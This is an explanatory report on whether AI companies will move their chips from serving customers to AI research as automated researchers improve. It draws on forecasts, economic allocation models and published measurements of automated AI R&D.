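# Whether the world's AI chips move from serving products to AI research as systems approach superintelligence

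## What AI chips are used for and what a shift to research would mean

AI chips are processors that carry out the huge numbers of parallel calculations that modern artificial intelligence requires. A company that controls these chips can use them to run finished AI systems for customers, such as the users of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or to build better AI. Compute is the usual word for the chips' capacity. Analysts measure it in chips, chip-hours, dollars or electric power, and often convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at calculations with 8-bit numbers.

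Forecasters disagree about what companies will do with their chips once AI systems can do AI research themselves. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to shift most of its compute to research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that most of the compute in new data centres will serve customers, because the profit from serving them has to pay for experiments and training.

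Whether AI chips move to research affects how fast AI improves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calls the total compute devoted to AI research and development "a crucial ingredient" in better capabilities in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Anthropic also has a direct commercial interest in the matter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

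Whether chips move to research also affects how much AI everyone else can use. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. During such a shortage, using more chips for research leaves fewer to serve customers. Separately, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that developers may stop licensing their best models and sell only products that they build on them, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed. A company that stopped licensing its best models could still use most of its chips to serve customers.

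### The uses of one company's chips

A company that trains its own models and sells access to them uses some of its chips for experiments. To test an idea, such as a new mix of training data, a researcher trains one small model with it and one without, compares the two, and repeats the test at a larger size if the idea helped. Many of these runs fail, and some produce whole models that the company never releases.

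A final training run produces the model that a developer releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and continues with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Final runs get most of the public attention, but they account for a minority of research spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

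Other chips generate synthetic data. An existing model writes text, a grading step removes the poor material, and the rest becomes training data for the next model. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI had GPT-4o generate about sixteen tokens (fragments of words) for each one worth keeping.

The dispute centres on AI agents that do research. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps. A research agent might read a codebase, propose a change, write an experiment, start it and interpret the result. It needs compute to run its model and additional compute to run its experiments. Dean counts the two separately and expects the experiments to use several times as much compute as the agents by late 2027. Running more agents would leave too few chips to test their ideas.

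The remaining chips mostly serve outside users. Some pay by subscription or by the token, and others use a free version. The chips do the same work in both cases, but a company short of compute can trim free access without immediately losing revenue. Companies also run cheaper models that check inputs and outputs for misuse. Dean puts this monitoring at 2 to 4% of the total, and it is simplest to count it as part of the activity being monitored.

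A company can largely move chips between these uses within its own fleet. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it schedules training around the hours of peak customer use, according to a source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Managers also move chips from one team to another. Google cut the allocation of a team under the researcher Noam Shazeer in favour of a different project shortly before he left for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

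Chips in a partner's cloud are harder to move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may lack the operational control to reassign this capacity. Including or excluding it can change an estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute by around 10 to 25%.

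### Why "training" and "inference" are the wrong categories

Popular accounts divide AI compute into training and inference. In training, chips adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its performance. In inference, chips run the model with those numbers fixed. Training and inference are techniques, and they don't correspond to research and serving customers, so answering a question about those purposes requires dividing compute by purpose instead.

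| Use of the chips | Technique | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Mostly training, with inference to test the results | Research |
| Final training runs | Training, with much inference in post-training | Research |
| Synthetic data | Inference | Research |
| AI agents working on research | Inference | Research |
| Company staff using the models for other work | Inference | Neither research nor serving |
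| Paying users | Inference | Serving |
| Free users | Inference | Serving |

Serving means inference for outside users, whether or not they pay, and internal inference means inference for the company's own staff and agents. Most of the internal inference relevant here is research, but some is not, such as when an accountant at Anthropic asks Claude about a spreadsheet. Published figures rarely separate research from other internal use. Tom's Hardware, working from the prospectus, could only estimate a single total for training, research and internal use.

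**Example – A shift that the usual categories miss**

A company with 100 units of compute might use 40 for experiments and training runs and 60 to serve customers. Two years later, it might still use 40 for experiments and training runs, but use 25 to run research agents and leave 35 for customers. Research would have grown from 40% to 65% of the company's compute. An analyst who sorted compute by technique would miss this change, because running research agents counts as inference and the split would be 40% training and 60% inference in both years.

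Even training involves a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training step strengthens whatever led to the good scores. Generating these attempts is inference, so Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does.

Rapid growth in inference hardware is also not clear evidence that the industry is preparing to serve customers, because a chip that suits a customer's agent suits a research agent equally well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of the world's capacity for agentic inference at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for compute as a whole. Dean expects research agents to run mostly on specialised inference chips.

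### The research share

A company's research share is its research compute divided by all the compute it uses. Research compute covers experiments, training runs, synthetic data and inference by AI systems that do research. The share is based on use rather than ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Capacity that Anthropic rents from Google, for example, counts toward Anthropic's total, not Google DeepMind's.

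Research compute is hard to measure for three reasons. First, the result depends on whether it is measured in dollars or calculations. Experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar of research may buy fewer completed calculations than Denain and Wu would expect from a dollar of final training. Second, outsiders cannot see how companies categorize their spending. Epoch AI could not establish how OpenAI separates "training" from "research" in its 2024 spending and added the two together. Third, an outside AI company that pays for Claude to write its training code appears in Anthropic's books as a customer, although the work is for research. Company accounts will therefore miss some of the world's research compute, and nobody has measured how much.

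For the world as a whole, the research share is a weighted average:

world research share = sum over all companies of (company's share of world compute × its own research share)

By definition, a company's research compute as a share of the world's compute equals the company's share of the world's compute multiplied by the fraction of its own compute that it uses for research. Adding these products for every user of AI chips gives the share of the world's compute used for research. The sum must therefore include the rest of the world as well as the well-known developers.

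Under the formula, the world research share can rise even if no company changes its split. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies A and B each use 10% of the world's compute, and that A devotes 60% of its compute to research and B 40%. Everyone else uses the remaining 80% and devotes 5% of it to research. The growth rates come from an illustration in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), in which the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

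| | Own research share (constant) | Share of world compute: start | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Company B | 40% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Rest of the world | 5% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **World research share** | | **14%** | **23%** | **41%** |

At the start, A contributes 6 percentage points to the world research share, B 4 and the rest of the world 4. After five years, they contribute 24, 16 and 1. The share has almost tripled, although nobody has moved any chips from serving customers to research.

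Growth of this kind has a limit. If A and B took over all the world's compute in equal parts, the world research share would stop at 50%, the average of their two splits, and could rise further only if a split changed. The world research share can also fall even as A and B raise their own. If A raised its research share to 70% and B raised its own to 50%, but each fell to 5% of the world's compute, the world research share would drop from 14% to 10.5%.

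An analyst can separate the two causes in real data by splitting the change in the world research share into two sums. The first adds up each company's change in research share, multiplied by its average share of world compute over the period. The second adds up each company's change in its share of world compute, multiplied by its average research share over the period. The two sums add up exactly to the change in the world research share.

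### Three different claims about a shift

People who predict a shift to research may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that a single company will use a larger share of its AI chips for research. Anyone could check this in the company's accounts if it published them in enough detail.

A wider claim concerns the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The share of their combined compute used for research can rise because individual companies change their own shares, or because compute moves to companies that use a larger share for research. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. If Anthropic used a larger share of its compute for research than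 SpaceXAI did, and neither company changed its share, that contract alone would raise the combined share.

The widest claim is about all of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so the rest of the world matters a great deal. If all five raised their research shares by ten percentage points overnight, the world research share would rise by less than five percentage points. The other chips are used to rank advertisements and social media posts, run openly available models, generate images and video, and work on problems in biology and robotics. Moving chips away from these uses can matter as much as a decision inside a research laboratory. When Meta moves chips from selecting Instagram content to its frontier developer, the world research share will probably rise even if that developer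 uses the same share of its chips for research as before.

Chip counts alone don't show how many chips are used for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives estimates for the five developers, but these combine research, training and inference into one total. Such totals supply the weights in the formula, while the research shares have to come from other sources.

### A smaller share of serving can be a larger amount

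When a company uses a larger share of its compute for research, the share used to serve customers usually falls. The amount of compute serving customers need not shrink, though, because total compute has been growing very quickly. If a company's compute triples in a year, the amount used for serving shrinks only if the serving share falls by more than two thirds, for example from 60% to under 20%.

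In Dean's forecast, among the more dramatic predictions of a shift, the leading company's serving share falls from about a third in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, but the compute it uses for serving grows roughly 27 times, from an average of 75,000 H100s to about 2 million. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a lower serving share than a year before but a higher serving bill.

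Chips also do more for customers as models become more efficient. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient and partly because its price is lower. The same number of chips can therefore provide customers with more AI over time. But demand may grow faster than supply, in which case customers will face usage limits or higher prices even though they receive more AI than before. A forecast that serving customers will take a smaller share of chips doesn't imply that customers will receive less AI, which would need a separate argument.

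### What "approaching superintelligence" means

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. For questions about chip use, systems approach superintelligence as they take over more of the research that produces their successors. Dean's three milestones are, in order, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and artificial superintelligence.

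Present systems are early on that path. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes AI as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies, and some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi's *AI #195* still treated superintelligent AI researchers as something that might or might not arrive within a year. All the evidence on how companies divide their chips comes from less capable systems than these, so any claim about what companies will do as they approach superintelligence is an extrapolation.

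## An economic model of how a company divides its chips

A company that wants the highest profit should move chips from customers to research as long as the next chip would earn more in research. Each move gains less than the one before, because the company tests its most promising ideas first and stops serving its lowest-paying customers first. It should stop when one more chip, which economists call the marginal chip, would earn the same in either use. The decision depends on what the marginal chip earns, not on the average across all chips. Even if research has created most of a company's value, another thousand chips may earn less in research than they would from customers.

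To apply this rule numerically, let s be the share of chips used for research, and suppose the rest serve customers. Research is worth v·s^a to the company and serving is worth p·(1−s)^a, where v and p set the value of each use and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. With a = 0.5, a company needs four times as many chips to double the value of either use.

A small increase in s adds value in research at the rate a·v·s^(a−1) and loses value in serving at the rate a·p·(1−s)^(a−1). At the best split the two rates are equal, so:

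v·s^(a−1) = p·(1−s)^(a−1)

s/(1−s) = (v/p)^(1/(1−a))

With a = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1−a) is 2, which gives the following splits.

| | v | p | s/(1−s) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Research doubles in value | 2 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Serving doubles in value | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Both double | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

In the last row the company earns twice as much and has no reason to move a single chip.

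The split is more sensitive to v and p when returns diminish slowly. If research doubles in value, its share rises to 70% with a = 0.2 and to 97% with a = 0.8. There is little evidence on the true value of a. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. That implies a value for a of about 0.7, although the researcher was talking about the speed of progress, not profit.

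The formula also holds for a company that can rent more chips. It would expand each use until the last chip added earned just enough to cover its rent, and the ratio between the two uses would stay the same. A larger fleet therefore doesn't change the split by itself, if returns diminish equally fast in both uses. The dispute about the research share is about whether better AI raises v faster than p.

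### How automated researchers could raise the value of research

People now do much of the thinking in AI research, and because few are good at it, a company cannot quickly hire many more. Extra chips can run more experiments, but someone has to design the experiments and interpret the results. An automated researcher removes this limit because chips can then supply the thinking too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into an equation. If one copy of an automated researcher needs c units of compute, K units run K/c copies. Algorithms that are A times as efficient run A times as many. The total supply of thinking, L, is the human staff H plus these copies:

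L = H + A·K/c

Research combines this thinking with experiment compute, E. Whitfill and Wu use a standard production function, a formula that converts inputs into output:

R = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, γ is the weight on experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. If thinking becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiment compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of experiment compute to thinking by σ%.

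When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers can replace many experiments with careful thought, such as by designing better tests or choosing which ones to run. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and good ideas go untested until there are enough chips to test them. When σ equals one, the formula becomes E^γ·L^(1−γ). Whitfill and Wu's estimates are above or below one, depending on how they count experiments.

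**Example – Doubling the chips in research**

A company's staff supply one unit of thinking. Experiments and thinking have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and agents running on one unit of chips can supply one more unit of thinking. Without agents, all the research chips run experiments. With agents, the company divides the chips almost evenly between agents and experiments, the best mix in this case. The table shows research effort.

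| | Staff only, 20 units of chips | Staff only, 40 units | With agents, 20 units | With agents, 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.90 | 1.95 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 7.5 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.5 |

If experiments and thinking are complements, doubling the chips adds less than 3% to research effort without AI agents, but almost doubles research effort with them. In this example, agents most increase the number of chips that research can absorb when the two are complements, as sceptics of rapid AI progress often argue they are. If they are substitutes, research could make good use of more chips even before automation.

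The result changes once agents exist and continue to improve. Suppose that agents become ten times as efficient while the number of research chips stays the same, and ignore the human staff. If thinking and experiments are complements, the company does best to cut the agents' share of research compute from 50% to 24% and run more experiments. Research effort becomes 2.3 times as large, and even infinitely efficient agents could only make it four times as large. If they are substitutes, the agents' share rises to 91% and research effort becomes 5.5 times as large, with no ceiling as agents improve further. Improvements in agents therefore raise v faster when thinking can replace experiments. The ceiling in the first case would be higher if the same improvements also reduced the compute that experiments need.

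Whitfill and Wu also consider a version in which useful experiments must be close in size to the best current model. As that model grows, each experiment needs more chips. Research may then need more compute just to run the same number of experiments, and each chip would contribute less to progress.

Inference Magazine objects that AI companies lack compute for experiments, not researchers, so running automated researchers would use chips that the experiments need. It also asks where a company would train its next model if its training cluster were busy running agents. It guesses very roughly that 60% of compute will serve customers, 30% will train the next model and 10% will run experiments. This is a good objection to predictions of millions of automated researchers that ignore the chips they would need. It is a weaker argument against a shift from serving to research, because a company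 short of compute for experiments could move chips from serving customers to running both agents and experiments.

Even with the best mix of the two, returns to research should eventually diminish. Whitfill and Wu describe the rate at which algorithms improve as:

rate of improvement = θ·A^φ·R^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. It plays much the same role as *a* in the simple formula. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. With compute fixed, automated research leads to explosive growth in algorithm quality if φ + λ > 1 for substitutes, but only if φ > 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion on their own. An explosion would greatly increase what each research chip achieves,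 but not necessarily its owner's earnings.

### Races, copying and the wait for results

Research may also pay by helping a company beat its rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a remark that Whitfill and Wu quote. In a race, extra research chips are worth the prize multiplied by how much they raise the company's chance of winning. If the prize is $2 trillion and the chips raise that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, they are worth $2 billion, even if they never improve a product. When every company adds research chips for this reason, their efforts partly cancel out. But a company that moved its chips back to serving customers while its rivals did not would risk losing the race, so chips can stay in research even though the companies gain little from it as a group.

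The prize shrinks if rivals can copy the winner. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how algorithms spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a method from public information. News of a breakthrough can also persuade rivals that an idea works and is worth reproducing. A company that copies avoids much of the cost of research, and Epoch AI considers that cost the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable.

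Copying and discounting both enter the simple formula through v. Suppose that a research result initially earns B per year, rivals erode this advantage at rate c, and the company discounts future income at rate r. The result is then worth:

v = B/(r + c)

With a discount rate r of 20% and c = 30%, v is 2B. If rivals copy faster and c rises to 80%, v falls to B. With a = 0.5, this lowers a company's best research share from 80% of its chips to 50%. A one-year delay before a result reaches customers has a smaller effect. At the same discount rate, it lowers v by 18% and the best research share from 80% to 73%.

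Automated research could raise v by shortening the delay. But if rivals have automated researchers too, they can reproduce a result or make it obsolete sooner, which lowers v. A company can protect its lead by keeping its best models for internal use, but it then loses the sales it could have made from them.

### Why serving also becomes more valuable

An agent that can write training code for its developer can also write software for a bank, and the bank will pay for it. Better AI therefore raises p as well as v. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the benefit will come from using AI throughout the economy. It estimates that R&D spending accounted for only 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988, while about half came from workers having more equipment and other capital.

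This history is indirect evidence about AI companies. It concerns the whole economy, in which human researchers were always expensive and scarce. It also concerns the average return to research, whereas a company's division of chips depends on the return from the last chip assigned to each use. And an AI company may capture a larger share of the gains from its own research than from the work its customers do with its products.

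If customers' demand never runs out, serving can absorb nearly all the growth in chips. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, total output rises in proportion to compute and labour. An AI company in such an economy might earn roughly the same amount from each extra serving chip, with no diminishing returns. If N is the total number of chips and x the number in research, the company would then maximise:

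v·√x + p·(N − x)

The best choice is x = (v/2p)², which doesn't depend on N. A company with 100 chips might use 50 for research. With 400 chips and the same v and p, it would still use 50, so the research share would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

However, v probably wouldn't stay the same. A method that makes a model 10% more efficient saves four times as many chips in a fleet four times the size, and a company pays for a discovery once but can use it on every chip. The example shows a real reason to move chips toward serving, but growth in serving also makes research more valuable.

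If a company cannot borrow or raise all the money it needs, sales have a further value because they pay for chips. A dollar of revenue may then be worth $1.50 to the company, in which case it should multiply p by 1.5. With v twice the original p and a = 0.5, this lowers the best research share from 80% to 64%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. While investors are willing to keep funding a company, a dollar of sales may be worth little more than a dollar to it, and it can favour research over serving products. But investors may judge the company partly by its sales, and if they lost confidence, revenue would become more valuable just when the company might want to move chips to research.

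### Cheaper AI and customer demand

Better algorithms let each chip serve more customers. This could free chips for research, or it could attract so much new use that serving needs more chips than before. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose that an efficiency gain e lets each chip do e times as much work for customers and that the price falls to 1/e of its former level. With a constant elasticity ε, use rises by a factor of e^ε. Each unit of use needs only 1/e as much compute, so serving compute changes by a factor of:

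e^ε × 1/e = e^(ε−1)

If AI becomes ten times as efficient and the elasticity is 0.7, serving compute is multiplied by 10^(−0.3), so it falls by about half. If the elasticity is 1.5, serving compute is multiplied by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. If the elasticity is exactly one, serving compute stays the same.

The derivation assumes that the company passes the whole saving on to customers, but a company short of chips may keep its prices high. If a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the price only by a factor of √10, serving compute falls to 56% of its former level even with an elasticity of 1.5. The derivation also assumes that only the price of the product changes. A more capable model can attract new uses at the same price, which would increase serving compute.

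Cheaper AI also changes the demand for research compute, because research agents run on the same chips. In the earlier example, a tenfold improvement in agents multiplied research effort per chip by 2.3 with complements and by 5.5 with substitutes. If the value of research rises with the square root of effort and the company can rent chips at a fixed price, research compute grows by the same factors. The table combines this growth with the change in serving compute for a company that starts with half its compute in research.

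| | Complements (research compute × 2.3) | Substitutes (research compute × 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand elasticity 0.7 (serving compute × 0.5) | 82% | 92% |
| Demand elasticity 1.5 (serving compute × 3.2) | 42% | 63% |

Research gains a larger share of the company's chips in three of the four cases. It loses share in the fourth, where customers respond strongly to lower prices and experiments limit what better agents can achieve. The percentages depend on invented starting values, but they illustrate why a forecaster needs to know how customers will respond to better AI as well as how it will affect research.

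### Epoch AI's argument about training and inference

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect a stable split of a different kind. A developer can improve its answers by training a better model or by using more inference on each question, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best. Based on a survey of such techniques, Epoch AI uses the rule of thumb that ten times more training can replace about ten times more inference.

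Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. It could increase training to 10 units, cut inference to 10, and give its users the same quality. Its total compute would fall from 101 units to 20. The saving disappears when training and inference are equal, so Epoch AI expects companies to spend comparable amounts on each.

The rate of exchange need not be one to one. Let β factors of ten in training replace α factors of ten in inference. If a company with training compute T and inference compute I takes a step of size t toward training, its total becomes:

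T·10^(βt) + I·10^(−αt)

This total is lowest where a tiny step in either direction leaves it unchanged, which requires βT = αI. The training share is then α/(α + β). If a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a hundredfold increase in inference compute, the company should use two thirds of its compute for training. Epoch AI tests this with 300 units. Starting from an even split, a small step toward training cuts the total to about 283 without losing quality. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to about 315.

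The argument holds even if the estimated rate of exchange is far off. One use would exceed the other tenfold only if α/β were above 10 or below 0.1, and the techniques in the survey come nowhere near that. But the argument depends on a company still being able to make the exchange. Most techniques work over only one or two orders of magnitude, and a company that has exhausted them could end up using far more compute for inference with no way to reduce it. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way its conclusion could fail. The argument also assumes that developers can predict demand, and it ignores that chips become cheaper between a model's training and its use.

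Even if the argument is right, a stable division between training and inference doesn't imply a stable research share, partly because that division leaves out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If a company used one unit of compute for serving and nine for experiments for every unit of final training, its research share would be 91%.

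The argument also covers all inference, whoever uses it, so a company could move inference from customers to research agents and stay at the optimum, even though its research share would rise.

Part of the reasoning can nevertheless apply to research as a whole. In the simple formula at the start, research and serving create value separately. But if a company earns from research only by offering customers a better or cheaper service, the two multiply each other. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* shows the effect for training: doubling a company's compute can more than double its output, because it can run more copies of a model and each copy is more efficient. Suppose that output equals algorithmic efficiency times serving compute, and that efficiency grows with research compute to the power a. The company then maximises s^a·(1−s), which gives:

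s = a/(1 + a)

If a = 1, the best research share is 50%, no matter how capable the models become or how much customers will pay. This result would no longer hold in a race for a prize beyond current sales, because research would then have a value that doesn't depend on serving.

Automation can also change the split by changing a. When AI does research, each improvement in algorithms increases the effort that goes into the next. Let r be the return to research without this feedback, and let k be the percentage by which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort. Over the long run, the exponent becomes:

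a = r/(1 − r·k)

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about one. The best research share is then 50% with no feedback (k = 0), 67% with k = 0.5 and 83% with k = 0.8. As r·k approaches one, progress becomes self-sustaining and the best share approaches 100%. These figures are upper limits for a company with unlimited patience. A company that discounts future income, or expects rivals to copy its results, would give research a smaller share. Epoch AI's reasoning supports a stable research share only while the feedback from AI to research stays constant, and automated research would strengthen that feedback.

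### How growth and takeoff models set the research share

Economists and forecasters have built larger models of AI progress, some covering the whole economy. Most of these models hold the share of chips used for research fixed or assume a path for it instead of solving for it, so their results are not independent evidence that chips will move to research.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, comes closest to solving for it. An imaginary planner divides the world's compute between training and inference to give people the greatest value from consumption over time. More training lets AI do more kinds of work, and more inference provides more digital workers for each kind. The planner also chooses how much to spend on software research, but this enters the model as a flow of money:

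growth rate of software efficiency = θ·S^(−φ)·I^λ

S is the current efficiency and I is research spending. The planner therefore never has to choose between using a chip to serve customers and using it to run experiments.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reproduces GATE results in which training takes 90% of compute in both 2024 and 2025. It notes that this differs greatly from the allocation in AI 2027 and suggests that GATE may count experiments as training. GATE also models a planner that counts benefits to everyone, whereas a company counts the part it can earn. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, so races and copying do not directly affect the split. An optional setting lets the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research.

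In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) studies how quickly AI could go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Part of the speed comes from using a growing fraction of the world's AI chips for the largest training run. In a simplified version without AI automation, the effective compute in that run, which also counts gains from better algorithms, grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the fraction can rise no further. The full model, described in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has production functions for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research, but it assumes the pace at which people increase their investment. Davidson's results therefore show how much a shift of chips would speed up AI, but not whether companies would choose to make one.

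Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds total compute and experiment compute constant. In its model, the amount of thinking grows in proportion to software quality, and no chips move from customers to research. This is a sensible way to estimate how far better software alone could go, but it would understate progress if companies responded to automation by giving research more chips.

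Whitfill and Wu split the company's decision into two problems. In the first, the company chooses its training compute, inference compute and total research effort over time. In the second, it chooses the cheapest combination of staff and experiment compute that provides that effort. Whitfill and Wu solve only the second problem. When they consider automated researchers, they assume that either all inference or a constant share of it serves research.

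Cunningham and colleagues also hold compute fixed at first, then let economic output finance more of it, with compute for experiments, research agents and training each growing in step with output. They do use the logic of the allocation rule within research. If a company minimises costs, each input's share of total spending depends on how strongly research effort responds to it. For example, an input receives 30% of spending if increasing it by 1% raises research effort by 0.3%. An outsider could therefore learn how useful research agents are from what companies spend on them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

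*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also includes an optimal allocation, in which a developer distributes labour and compute across research tasks to get the most research output. Customers do not compete for the chips in this model. The paper leaves the division of compute among its roles in AI research to future work.

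## Whether automated researchers turn more compute into more progress

Economic models of AI research assume that automated researchers make research chips more productive. Testing this requires a measure of progress per unit of compute, but most published studies measure how quickly an agent finishes a task or how much work an employee does in an hour. An agent that writes an experiment ten times faster than a person saves labour, but the experiment still occupies the same chips for the same time. The agent can get more progress from those chips by picking a better experiment or making training code more efficient.

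### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

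The score measures compute efficiency, since code that runs 52 times as fast on the same hardware finishes the same training in about 2% of the chip time. It leaves out the compute Claude uses while searching for improvements. A bigger problem is that a small training program may have far more room for improvement than the code behind a frontier model. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip, that is already 50% efficient. No researcher, human or AI, could more than double its efficiency. A 52-fold gain on the test could therefore come with less than a twofold gain in the code that uses most of Anthropic's compute.

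METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raises a similar concern about public benchmarks of AI research. Most report no human baseline, or only a baseline for 8 or 40 hours of work. Agents may also solve toy problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms used at the frontier.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more open-ended test, in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

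This comes closer to measuring progress per unit of compute, because Anthropic reports what the compute cost. But it gives no such figure for the two researchers, who may have run far fewer experiments. If each worked a 40-hour week, the agents also worked ten times as many hours. Their higher score could therefore reflect more experiments as well as better ones. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which seriously limits what it can show about whether small experiments can replace large ones.

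Better judgement would save chips because a team would run fewer useless experiments. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human had room to improve, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The improvement between models is more informative, although it also relies on Claude as the judge.

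A test that varied the compute budget would be even more useful. METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026, partly does this by measuring when AI agents become more expensive than humans. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the measure provides information about what AI can do alone but very little about how much it speeds up human researchers. In earlier work, METR found that people working with AI sometimes did worse than people working without it.

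### From faster work to faster progress

Several of the published measurements from inside Anthropic are of labour. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An analysis by METR (2026) offers two explanations for the increase. Claude may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending much of the time saved on other work because extra code was of little use. Or Claude may have sped up coding far less, but extra code was so useful that researchers chose to produce much more of it.

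Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's AI research and development is automated. It rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction at AL3, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. The index could rise to 100% without any change in progress per chip if agents ran the same experiments that people would have run.

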